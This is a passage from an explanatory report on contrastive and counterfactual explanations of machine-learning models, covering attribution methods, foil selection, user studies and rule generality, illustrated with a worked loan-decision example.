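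- Input erasure deletes each token in turn and measures how much the difference changes.

To apply erasure to the loan model, we set missed payments to the average and subtract each new score from the original. The reject score falls from 1 to 0, a difference of 1, and the refer score rises from 0 to 2, a difference of −2. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 1 − (−2) = 3, as in the table.

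Yin and Neubig tested their versions on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". They wrote rules to identify the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "teenagers", and measured how highly each method ranked it. On GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally did better, while the ordinary ones did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew when the decisive word was further away. But the test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to. If the model relies on something else, a method could still score well by giving plausible but wrong explanations.

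Jacovi and colleagues carry out the subtraction inside the network. A neural classifier converts its input into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and the final layer computes each score as a weighted sum of these numbers. Their method works as follows:

1. Subtract the foil's final-layer weights from the fact's. The result, u, is a direction in the space of hidden representations.
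2. Keep only the part of the hidden representation h that lies along u. In symbols, this is (uuᵀ / uᵀu)h.
3. Remove a word or concept and measure how much this changes the fact's share of the two probabilities, p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)).

Anything at right angles to u adds equally to both scores, so the method can discard it without affecting the contrast. For "reject rather than refer" in the loan model, u gives missed payments a weight of 3 and income a weight of 0.

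As a check, Jacovi and colleagues trained a model on texts with artificial marker words that distinguished particular pairs of labels, and the method found the markers. They then studied a model that judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral. Earlier research had shown that such models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences use the same words. Removing information about word overlap changed the share by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral", but by only 0.006 when it was "contradiction". So overlap is a reason for choosing entailment over neutrality but hardly one for choosing it over contradiction, a distinction that an ordinary attribution would miss. A result near zero doesn't show that the model ignored the concept, because the removal technique only tests whether the final layer used it, and an earlier layer may have done so.

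The most useful test of subtraction so far is *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that translate spoken English into French, Italian and Spanish. An Italian translation of "I am curious" normally needs either "curioso" or "curiosa", depending on the speaker's gender. The method masks parts of the recording and measures how the probabilities of the two forms change.

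They found that subtracting probabilities often gives an explanation that isn't really contrastive. When the chosen word is much more probable than the foil, the foil's probability is too small to affect the result. For example, suppose masking one stretch of sound makes the whole word harder to hear, cutting the probability of "curiosa" from 0.9 to 0.45 and that of "curioso" from 0.001 to 0.0005. The model still prefers the feminine form by 900 to 1, so the sound didn't affect the choice of gender, but subtraction gives it an importance of about 0.45. On English–French data, the maps from this method had a correlation of 0.93 with non-contrastive maps.

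Conti and colleagues replaced subtraction with Jacovi and colleagues' measure, which is the change in the chosen word's share of the two words' combined probability. In the example above, this correctly gives 0. The correlation with ordinary maps fell to 0.33. When they deleted the 2% of the input that the subtraction method ranked as most important, the model produced one of the two forms of the word in fewer than 20% of cases. With the share-based method, the model still produced one of them in more than 30% of cases after they deleted the top 20% of the input.

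This result counts against subtracting probabilities but not against subtracting scores. If both words are single tokens, the chosen word's share depends only on the difference between their scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, this difference is log 900 both before and after the masking. People who apply these methods should therefore check which quantity their software subtracts.

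Conti and colleagues also found that feminine words switched gender more often than masculine ones. When they deleted the most important 5% of the input, more than 70% of the feminine words that the model still translated became masculine. The rate in the other direction never rose much above 30%. They suggest that the masculine form may be a default that no particular sound triggers, in which case no deletion could reverse it. Similarly, the loan model approves the average applicant rather than referring them, by 4 points to 2, but both features contribute 0 because the whole difference comes from the constants. In such cases, the right answer to "why X rather than Y?" is that nothing in the input made the difference.

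### Weight of evidence

A model's starting preference matters in a different way for methods based on weight of evidence, a statistical measure that dates back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it for explaining classifiers. For some evidence e, a fact h and a foil h′, the weight of evidence is

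log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

This compares how likely the evidence is if h is true with how likely it is if h′ is true. A positive number favours the fact and a negative one the foil. In their example, a fever is twice as likely in patients who have flu as in those who do not, so it has a weight of log 2 in favour of flu. That says nothing about how common flu is. Bayes' rule connects the two:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before it + weight of evidence

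Suppose a bank's model refers twice as many applicants as it rejects, and that 60% of the rejected applicants but only 20% of the referred ones have missed more payments than average. Before we know anything about an applicant, the odds of rejection rather than referral are 1 to 2. Learning that the applicant has missed more payments than average multiplies the odds by 3, to 3 to 2. People often neglect base rates, so it helps to show the starting odds and the multiplier separately.

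In a softmax classifier, a score difference corresponds to the log odds after the evidence, so it does not separate the log odds before the evidence from what the evidence adds. The constant in 3m − 2 is the log odds for an average applicant. It can't be treated as the log odds before the evidence, because the model may reject and refer people in quite different proportions from those the constant implies.

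The weights of several pieces of evidence add up, but we have to calculate each weight given the evidence already counted. Low income and missed payments often go together, so once we know about one, the other adds less. The total is the same in any order, though each feature's share can change.

When a model has many possible outputs, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose ruling them out in stages. A diagnostic system might first explain why the evidence favours viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then why it favours one virus over the rest. This covers every alternative without comparing the chosen disease with thousands of others at once. The method also requires an estimate of how likely the features are among cases with a given output, which an ordinary classifier does not provide. Their experiments indicate that a limited sample is enough to estimate this accurately.

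### Pertinent negatives and foil trees

All of these methods assign weights to features the input has, but sometimes the natural answer cites something that is missing. Doctors use the term "pertinent negative" for a symptom whose absence matters to a diagnosis. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The absence of chills and sputum points to flu.

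The method finds a pertinent negative, the smallest addition to an input that would change the model's output. For a handwritten 3, this was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. The method adjusts the addition step by step to minimise the sum of three penalties: for failing to change the output, for the size of the addition and, optionally, for producing an unrealistic input. The third penalty uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal examples, which reconstructs unusual ones badly. The method also finds a pertinent positive, the smallest part of the input that produces the same output by itself.

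The method chooses the foil, because its search moves towards whichever other output is easiest to reach. In the digit example, nobody had asked why the digit was not a 5. In the loan model, if we count extra income and extra missed payments as additions, the only output the rejected applicant can reach is approval, by adding income, because further missed payments strengthen the case for rejection. The method would therefore cite the missing income even if the applicant had asked why they were not referred.

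van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, start from the foil instead. They fit a small decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes/no tests, to the model's outputs on cases similar to the one in question. The tree learns only to separate the foil from everything else. Each end point, or leaf, corresponds to a set of conditions. The method finds the leaf that contains the case and the nearest leaf that predicts the foil, removes the conditions they share, and reports the rest.

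For the rejected applicant and the foil "refer", both leaves might require an income more than 10,000 euros below average, but one would also require an above-average number of missed payments and the other an average number or fewer. The method would drop income and report the missed payments.

On three standard datasets and four types of model, the explanations averaged 1.33 conditions. The trees scored an average of 0.93 out of 1 for agreement with the models they imitated. But that score measures how well a tree recognises the foil in general, not whether the reported difference would change the model's output in a particular case. For three of the four models on a diabetes dataset, the method sometimes found no difference.

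van der Waa and colleagues point out that the nearest leaf may cover only a few cases, or classify them badly. They suggest that a more distant leaf could give a longer explanation that applies more widely. In their tests they used the second most likely output as the foil, and they acknowledge that this may not be the contrast the user wants.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Pertinent negatives and foil trees both come close to counterfactual explanations, since they describe how the input would have to differ. Yin and Neubig distinguish contrastive explanations, which give the reason the model chose the fact, from counterfactual ones, which show how to get the foil. But Geibinger and colleagues note that some logic-based research uses "contrastive explanation" for a smallest set of features whose change would alter the classification, which this report calls a counterfactual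 explanation.

In the loan model, the counterfactual and the attribution give different numbers. With one missed payment above average, approve scores 3 + 2i and reject scores 1, so approval requires i to be greater than −1. The applicant therefore needs just over 10,000 euros more income. This is about half the gap to the average, because a counterfactual changes income only enough to cross the decision boundary, whereas the attribution of +4 covers the whole gap. For referral, the applicant needs one fewer missed payment.

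The difference matters most when there are more than two outputs. In a model that can reject, approve or refer applicants, missed payments might contribute +2 to "reject rather than approve", with reject leading approve by exactly 2 points. An applicant might infer that removing the missed payments would put them on the border between rejection and approval, but they would in fact be referred. The attribution is correct for reject and approve but doesn't account for refer.

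Linear attributions are also poor guides to the effect of larger changes. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss someone who thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told it has three wings, they would assume the bee had lost one, but two wings might persuade them that it was a fly. To believe it was a spider, they would need to hear that it had both eight legs and no wings. A linear attribution can't express this with one number for wings and another for legs, but a counterfactual can because it describes a complete alternative case.

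Usually there are many such cases. The model would approve the applicant if their income were just over 10,000 euros higher and their missed payments stayed the same. It would also approve them with the same rise in income and one fewer missed payment, or with just over 20,000 euros more and one additional missed payment. The first change is the smallest, since the others alter both features. But if the question is simply how to avoid rejection, there is no obvious way to decide whether 10,000 euros is a smaller change than one missed payment. The model does not specify how many euros are equivalent to one missed payment, so someone has to decide.

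The same problem arises in systems that reason with explicit rules. In *Rethinking Explanations*, Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider a company that hires Alice and rejects Bob. Both are qualified, but only Alice counts as an AI expert. Under the company's rules, Bob would have been hired if he had either published or worked in machine learning. Separate explanations of Alice's success and Bob's failure might have little in common, and Bob would have to compare them himself. Their method looks for an explanation of the foil that shares as much as possible with the explanation of the fact. Alice was hired because of her publications, so publishing is the closer comparison for Bob, although working in the field might be easier for him.

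Mittelstadt and colleagues note that people affected by a decision may want to know what they could do differently next time. In the loan model, an applicant can't undo a missed payment, and with it on record, reject scores 1 and refer scores 0 whatever the income, so the applicant can't get a referral. A search restricted to features the applicant can change would correctly find no counterfactual for the foil "refer". The contrastive explanation would still be true, and the applicant would still need it if the bank had recorded the missed payment by mistake.

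## Which foil to choose, and whether contrast helps people

Most contrastive methods need someone to supply a foil, but people usually just ask "why?" *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio because the cake has to stay cool and is too big for the fridge. If the owner asks why the cake is outside, "because it has to stay cool" is true but unhelpful, since the owner already knows that and wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge. According to Miller, people are good at inferring an unstated foil. Software usually has much less context to go on.

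Sometimes the user has no foil in mind. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, showed people the outputs of an automated text classifier and asked what explanation they wanted. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted none. When it did not, they tended to prefer an explanation of how the system worked, although the answers depended on whether people chose from a list or wrote freely. So even a surprised user may want something other than a comparison with the output they expected.

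### Ways to choose a foil

The simplest option is to ask the user which outcome they expected. This guarantees a relevant foil if the user has one in mind, but it adds a step.

A system can instead use the model's second choice as the foil. For the rejected loan applicant (i = −2, m = 1), that is referral, so the explanation would cite only the missed payment. An applicant who had hoped for approval would learn nothing about the effect of their income. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) object in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that such foils reflect the model's ranking of the options, which may be very different from the user's.

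Choosing the nearest case with a different output has a similar problem. Which case is nearest depends on how the method weighs features such as income and missed payments, and people may weigh them differently. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the counterfactuals people preferred matched the nearest ones only 63.81% of the time. A model of how users choose, based on a further study of 41 people in credit scenarios, predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy.

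The remaining option is to predict what the user expected. *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021) argues that explanation systems may need to do this, but that it is generally difficult. Spillner and colleagues propose keeping a record of past interactions with each user to estimate which of the robot's facts and rules the user doesn't share. The cake's owner might not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that it is cool outside. They might also know both but think that cakes shouldn't be kept on a patio. Telling the owner the fact or rule they don't share answers the question without anyone naming the foil. But this proposal requires a system that reasons from explicit facts and rules, which a neural network doesn't do.

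Even detecting that a user disagrees is hard. In a study by Selim (2026), 30 people judged image captions while a camera recorded their gaze. Software trained on the individual user's gaze detected disagreement with a balanced accuracy of 0.684, compared with 0.570 for software trained on people in general and 0.5 for guessing. Detecting that someone disagrees with a caption also doesn't show which caption they expected.

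### How people infer a foil

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people work out which foil someone has in mind. They recruited 200 people in the United States and showed them 15 short vignettes, made up of five scenarios in three versions each. In one scenario, Sally opens a window in a hot room. Each participant was in one of four groups of about 50, and each group answered a different question about every vignette, choosing from three options:

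- Foil selection: what did someone who asked "Why did Sally open the window?" mean?
- Prior expectation: what could happen next? (This group did not know what Sally did.)
- Closeness: which alternative is closest to what happened?
- Hindsight expectation: what could have happened instead?

Besch and Gerstenberg then compared how often each group chose each of the 45 options. Foil choices correlated with hindsight expectation at .82, with closeness at .62 and with prior expectation at .58. Hindsight expectation alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, and adding the other two measures raised this only to 72%. In a separate analysis of individual choices, prior expectation predicted foils worse than assuming that all three options were equally likely.

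This suggests that the foil is often not what people would have predicted. In one version of the window scenario, another character, Frank, wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might well expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural question is why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. A system that took a user's prediction as the foil could therefore answer the wrong question.

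The .82 may overstate how well hindsight explains foil choice, because "What could have happened instead?" is very close to asking for the foil directly. The hindsight and prior expectation answers also had a correlation of .86, so the study can't separate their effects cleanly. Participants chose from ready-made options. They also assumed the questioner knew everything they did, whereas a bank's customer knows much less about the loan model than the bank does.

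Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, drew 50 answers from each model for every question, and checked whether the model's most common foil was also people's. Llama-3.1-70B matched people in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. With three options, random choice would match in about 5, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. The models had to answer with a single letter, without working through the question, and newer models may do better. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people using chatbots may need to state the foil.

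### Whether contrast helps people learn

Buçinca and colleagues tested predicted foils in a task where people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity and the indoor group setting Natalie likes. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility.

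To predict the foil, they collected choices that other people had made without AI help and fitted a scoring formula to those choices. The foil was the highest-scoring exercise other than the AI's suggestion. They then subtracted the foil's weighted features from those of the AI's suggestion, much as we subtracted scores in the loan model, and used GPT-4 to turn the differences into prose.

They analysed results from 628 participants, who each did five tasks alone, 14 under one of five conditions, and five more alone. The measure of learning was the score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the score on the first five. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

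| Condition | Adjusted final score | Effect compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contrast with the participant's own earlier answer | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The most important comparison is between predicted foils and ordinary explanations. The effect was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), which is good evidence that this kind of contrastive explanation helps people learn. The evidence that the foil has to be a good one is weaker. Predicted foils beat random ones by 0.26, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest this is partly because even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable choice, which would not be true of a random medical treatment.

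Using the participant's own answer as the foil did not produce significantly more learning than ordinary explanations, even though it should have been ideal because the foil did not have to be predicted. Participants also felt less competent than with explanations they received before deciding. This is a drawback of asking users first, at least when they must commit to an answer that the AI then criticises.

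Contrast did not improve decisions made with the AI's help. Accuracy was 56% with predicted foils and 58% with ordinary explanations, a nonsignificant effect of −0.15. Overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted, was 58% in both groups (an effect of 0.03). With random foils it was 54%, which was also not a significant difference (−0.12). When the AI was wrong, people with AI support were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. The design may have hidden a benefit of contrast, because whenever the AI made a poor suggestion, the predicted foil was a poor choice too.

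There are further reasons for caution about the learning result. The predicted foil was always a wrong answer that people often give, so participants may have benefited from seeing common mistakes corrected, whether or not the explanation took the form of a contrast. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded people who scored close to chance, but only from the groups with AI support, which may have inflated those groups' advantage over the group without AI. This exclusion doesn't affect the comparison between predicted foils and ordinary explanations. Finally, the study tested learning only immediately after the tasks.

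### Explaining the actions of software agents

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied explanations of what BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents do. These are programs that choose actions using explicit goals, conditions and preferences. For example, an agent that wants coffee might fetch its own staff card to get into the kitchen. A full explanation lists six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to going to a shop. An explanation of why it fetched its own card rather than borrowing one lists only two factors, that it had a card and that it prefers using its own.

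In a test on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the longer the full explanation was, the more the contrastive one shortened it. Once full explanations had more than about 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant. If the user doesn't name a foil, Winikoff's method includes every factor that is relevant to at least one possible foil. This avoids guessing the foil but loses some of the brevity.

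Winikoff then showed people three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. Participants saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and 104 responses remained after quality checks. Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones (medians of 3.5 and 3.0 out of 5 for the robot, and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone). But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

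When participants later compared the two explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in the first two scenarios and the full one in the next two, and had no significant preference in the last two. The two scenarios where they preferred the full explanation show how much the choice of foil matters. In one, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The foil was tossing the pancake, so the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", which left out that the first side was ready. In the other, a drone has accepted a request to guide a rescuer but flies to a charging station instead. The foil was charging the battery, so the contrastive explanation was that the drone was not yet at the station, and it didn't mention that the battery was low. Most people would presumably have wanted to know why the drone wasn't guiding the rescuer.

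In these two scenarios, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received the full one. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations can reduce confidence. The drone's full explanation may also have seemed odd, because it said there had been no new requests just after participants had read about the request to guide a rescuer. Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation. They raised confidence compared with full explanations in the first two scenarios, but improved people's sense of understanding the system in only one of the six. That result (p = 0.04) is weak evidence, given the number of separate tests.

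### Whether people understand the model better

Feeling that you understand a system is different from being able to predict what it will do. Yin and Neubig tested prediction by asking 10 graduate students in machine learning which of two words GPT-2 had chosen to continue a sentence. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. Contrastive attributions improved on ordinary ones by about one and a half percentage points with both methods tested:

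| Attribution method | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| Input erasure | 63.1% | 64.6% |

Yin and Neubig report that these gains are statistically significant, but they are small. With input erasure, the share of explanations that students called useful rose much more, from 46.5% to 64.9%. Accuracy increased when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word but fell slightly, from 79% to 77%, when it had chosen the correct one.

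Counterfactual explanations improved people's performance on a task in several studies but not in others, according to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a review which found that only 7% of papers that propose a method for generating counterfactuals include any test with users. In the paper's own experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. They saw feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature, or no explanation.

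Only the people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. They also chose to rely on the AI more often, though this difference disappeared when three of the house's ten features were hidden. Single counterfactuals had no significant effect on either measure. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between ranges and the other kinds of explanation, so their conclusion that ranges are clearly superior is too strong. They also treat better price estimates as a sign of understanding the model, although participants could have done well by staying close to its prediction, which they were shown. When participants had to predict the AI's output themselves, no kind of explanation helped significantly.

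A counterfactual can even confuse people. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that, in a loan task, people shown counterfactual explanations understood the AI's information less well than people who had the AI's help without an explanation. They also understood their explanations less well than people shown feature-based ones. Six participants still called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

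### Why success on one measure does not establish another

These experiments measured at least four things: whether people like an explanation, whether they trust or rely on the system, whether they can predict its outputs, and whether they get better at the task. An explanation could do well on one measure and badly on another. A persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. An explanation may teach someone about exercise but nothing about how the AI chose pilates, and it could teach them about exercise even if it were wrong about the AI.

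The studies that measured more than one outcome support this. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much participants learned and how competent they felt. People who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, made more accurate decisions with its help but also accepted more of its wrong suggestions. Ratings are also a poor guide to understanding. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which collected more than 2,100 responses, found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them work out what a model would do with a changed input.

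Confidence can also rise with hardly any gain in understanding, so measuring confidence alone can make explanations look more helpful than they are. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

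Participants in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system, generally found contrastive explanations satisfying and helpful, but they also reported a greater workload, probably because they had more to read. One participant, however, thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

Concentrating on one contrast may also stop people from noticing other things. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* describes an experiment in which 340 adults looked for patterns that predicted an outcome. Committing to one contrast, such as why this person rather than another did something, made them less likely to discover other predictive patterns. This may not matter to someone with one question about one decision, but an auditor who only asked why the loan model rejects people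 rather than referring them would never find out that it uses income.

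## Generality: how many cases an explanation covers

An auditor who has an explanation of one rejected application will want to know whether it also applies to the next applicant. An explanation that applies to more cases is more general, but researchers use "generality" for at least five different things:

| Meaning | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|
| One cause explains many events | Low income explains why the model approved neither Anna, whom it rejected, nor Ben, whom it referred |
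| An explanation holds for many inputs | A rule applies to 30 of 100 applicants |
| An explanation changes little when the input changes little | With 100 euros more income, an attribution of +4 becomes +3.98 |
| An explanation holds for other models | Missed payments also explain another bank's rejections |
| A method works on many kinds of model | SHAP works on the loan model and on neural networks |

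Mucsányi and colleagues list "generality/sensitivity/continuity" as a single property, but holding for many inputs is different from being stable under small changes to an input. For example, among applicants with one extra missed payment, the loan model rejects one whose income is 10,100 euros below average and approves one whose income is 9,900 euros below. The explanation has to change sharply between them because the decision does. An explanation that stayed the same would be stable but wrong about one applicant.

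A method that works on many kinds of model can still produce explanations that each cover very few cases. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced a rule-finding method of the same name. They call it model-agnostic because it only needs to run the model on chosen inputs, and they applied it to text, images and tables. When they used it on a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be re-arrested, the average rule covered only 1.1% of cases.

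### Unification and what-if questions

Philosophers have valued generality for different reasons. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science improves our understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, the kinetic theory derives several laws about gases from the motion of molecules, so we no longer have to accept each law separately. Philip Kitcher developed this idea into a theory that the best explanations derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns of argument. James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed in 2003 that an explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened had things been different.

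Friedman and Kitcher focus on how many facts an explanation unifies, while Woodward and Hitchcock focus on how many changes to the situation it still applies under. The loan model's three formulas do well by both standards. A counterfactual explanation for one applicant unifies no facts, but it answers one what-if question.

In Woodward's tradition, an explanation combines a cause with a general claim that links it to the outcome. The claim must hold in the actual circumstances, but it need not hold in all possible ones. Pressing the pedal explains why a car sped up, even though pressing it would have done nothing if the pedal had been disconnected. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if its claim holds in a wider range of circumstances.

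Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, argue that this treats two virtues, breadth and guidance, as one. An explanation with more breadth holds in more circumstances. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and Mary, who has the gene, goes bungee-jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" has more breadth than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", which fails wherever people have nowhere to jump. An explanation with more guidance specifies more precisely what has the effect. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" fails if the cholesterol is high-density. Replacing "cholesterol" with "low-density cholesterol" doesn't make the claim true in more circumstances, but it specifies which kind of cholesterol has the effect. Rules about AI models can improve in both ways.

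### Whether people prefer broad explanations

In a 1993 study, Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who had gained weight, felt tired and had an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms, but Cheryl might instead have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus. People rated pregnancy as a better explanation than the three causes together, and they preferred explanations that covered more of the symptoms.

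Lombrozo (2007) objected in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that people may have chosen pregnancy just because it was more likely. Three separate misfortunes rarely happen together, and the participants' own estimates implied that all three together were less probable than pregnancy.

To separate the two factors, Lombrozo invented a planet of 750 aliens, one of whom had two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Lombrozo then told another 144 students how many aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50. In the most extreme version, the other two affected 610 and 620, so an alien was about ten times as likely to have both of them as to have the single disease. Over a third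 of the students who saw this version still chose the single disease.

The students took the numbers into account, but they answered as if the single disease had started out about four times as likely as the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because 69% of them solved a problem that required combining two probabilities, and those who solved it were not significantly more likely to choose the pair. In a further experiment, students saw the sick aliens on screen instead of reading totals, and committing to an unlikely single cause could lead them to overestimate how common that cause was. But people abandoned their preference for one cause when the probabilities unambiguously favoured two.

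Both of Lombrozo's explanations accounted for the same two symptoms, so the experiments tested a preference for fewer causes rather than for breadth. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, helps to separate the two. The preference for one cause over two was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain and modest when there was only one. This suggests that a single cause appeals partly because it accounts for several things at once. The preference reversed with another causal structure.

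Broad explanations also appeal to young children. In *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues asked five-year-olds either to explain what they observed or to report it. Those who explained were more likely to favour the hypothesis that accounted for more observations.

These findings are a reason to give broad explanations of AI models, but equally a reason to be cautious about them. If people will accept a single cause when the odds are ten to one against it, they may also accept a single broad reason for a model's decisions when the model used several.

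### General causes and unusual ones

People also like explanations that cite something unusual, and unusual causes apply to few cases. *Human-friendly Explanations* illustrates this conflict with an example from Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko (2011). Students pass a course by giving a presentation, but if the teacher asks questions afterwards, they must also answer correctly. A student who has not studied has a 10% chance of answering correctly. The teacher questions one such student, who fails.

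If a teacher questions 95 students in 100, an unprepared student has a 14.5% chance of passing, and the natural explanation for a failure is that the student didn't study. If the teacher questions only 2 in 100, an unprepared student has a 98.2% chance of passing, and Molnar thinks a better explanation is that the teacher asked the student questions.

Molnar thinks abnormal causes make better explanations than general ones, and that a general cause makes a good explanation when nothing abnormal has happened. For example, "The house is expensive because it is big" is a good general explanation. But if the house has two balconies, which is rare, the balconies may be the better explanation even if size adds just as much to the predicted price.

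This is reasonable advice for explaining one surprising case, but the conflict arises partly because the foil is unstated. In the course with few questions, if we compare the student with other unprepared students, most of whom passed, the difference is that the teacher asked this student questions. If we compare the student with a well-prepared student who was also asked questions, the difference is preparation. Which cause to cite therefore depends on the comparison. Molnar's ranking also suits applicants better than auditors, because an auditor could collect explanations of unusual cases for a long time without learning how the model treats ordinary ones.

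### Coverage and rule precision

When an explanation is a rule, researchers measure its generality by coverage, the share of cases that meet the rule's conditions. They report coverage together with rule precision, the share of covered cases in which the model gives the output the rule predicts.

Suppose 100 people apply for loans. Thirty have one extra missed payment (m = 1) and the rest have none (m = 0). Twelve of the 30 have incomes more than 10,000 euros below average (i below −1). The model approves applicants with one extra missed payment only if i is above −1, so it rejects these 12 and approves the other 18.

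| Rule | Coverage | Rule precision |
|---|---|---|
| One extra missed payment, so rejected | 30% | 40% |
| One extra missed payment and i below −1, so rejected | 12% | 100% |
| One extra missed payment, so reject scores higher than refer | 30% | 100% |

Adding the income condition makes the rule reliable by stating when the missed payment leads to rejection, much as "low-density" does for cholesterol. The last rule becomes reliable without becoming narrower, because it sets referral as the foil and income doesn't affect that contrast. This replaces an outcome that depends on other circumstances with one that doesn't, as the move from bungee-jumping to risk-taking did.

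The broader claim is also weaker because it concerns two scores, not the model's decision. It covers 30 applicants, but the model approved 18 of them, so the claim answers "why reject rather than refer?" for only the other 12. Restated in terms of decisions, the claim is that the model never refers an applicant with one extra missed payment. This is true of all 30 applicants but does not distinguish rejection from approval. When two rules differ in coverage, it is therefore worth checking whether they predict the same thing.

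Mucsányi and colleagues claim that linear models with few features are general by definition, since similar outcomes follow whenever the cited causes occur. Here too, it matters whether "outcome" means the score or the decision. In the loan model, an extra missed payment always adds 1 to the reject score, but it led to rejection in only 40% of the cases above.

The rule with the income condition covers only 12% of applicants, but it covers every rejection, so no rule that predicts rejection with 100% precision could cover more. Explanations of rare outputs will always have low coverage, so it makes little sense to prefer an explanation of an approval to an explanation of a rejection because it covers more applicants.

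### How the anchors method finds a rule

Ribeiro and colleagues developed anchors because users of LIME could not tell which other cases an explanation applied to. In one example, LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in a review that a model had classified as positive, and a negative weight in a review classified as negative. A reader who saw only the first explanation might conclude that "not" generally counts towards a positive classification. The anchors were "not bad" for the positive review and "not good" for the negative one. If a new review contains neither pair of words, the reader knows that neither rule applies.

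The method tests rules on variations of the case. For text, it replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same type. For tables, it keeps the values in the rule and draws the others from real data. *MAnchors* (2025) states the goal formally: among the rules r that are true of the case,

maximise Coverage(r), subject to P(Precision(r) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the required precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 95%, and δ is the accepted risk of error in estimating it, which they set to 5%. Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the search builds rules up one condition at a time:

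1. Start with an empty rule, which covers everything.
2. Make new candidates by adding one condition that is true of the case.
3. Run the model on variations that meet each candidate's conditions to estimate its precision. Most of the runs go to candidates that are hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the 10 most precise candidates.
5. If a candidate is almost certainly precise enough, save it, unless an earlier success has higher coverage.
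6. Return to step 2 with the remaining candidates, dropping any whose coverage is already lower than that of the saved rule. Adding conditions can never increase coverage.

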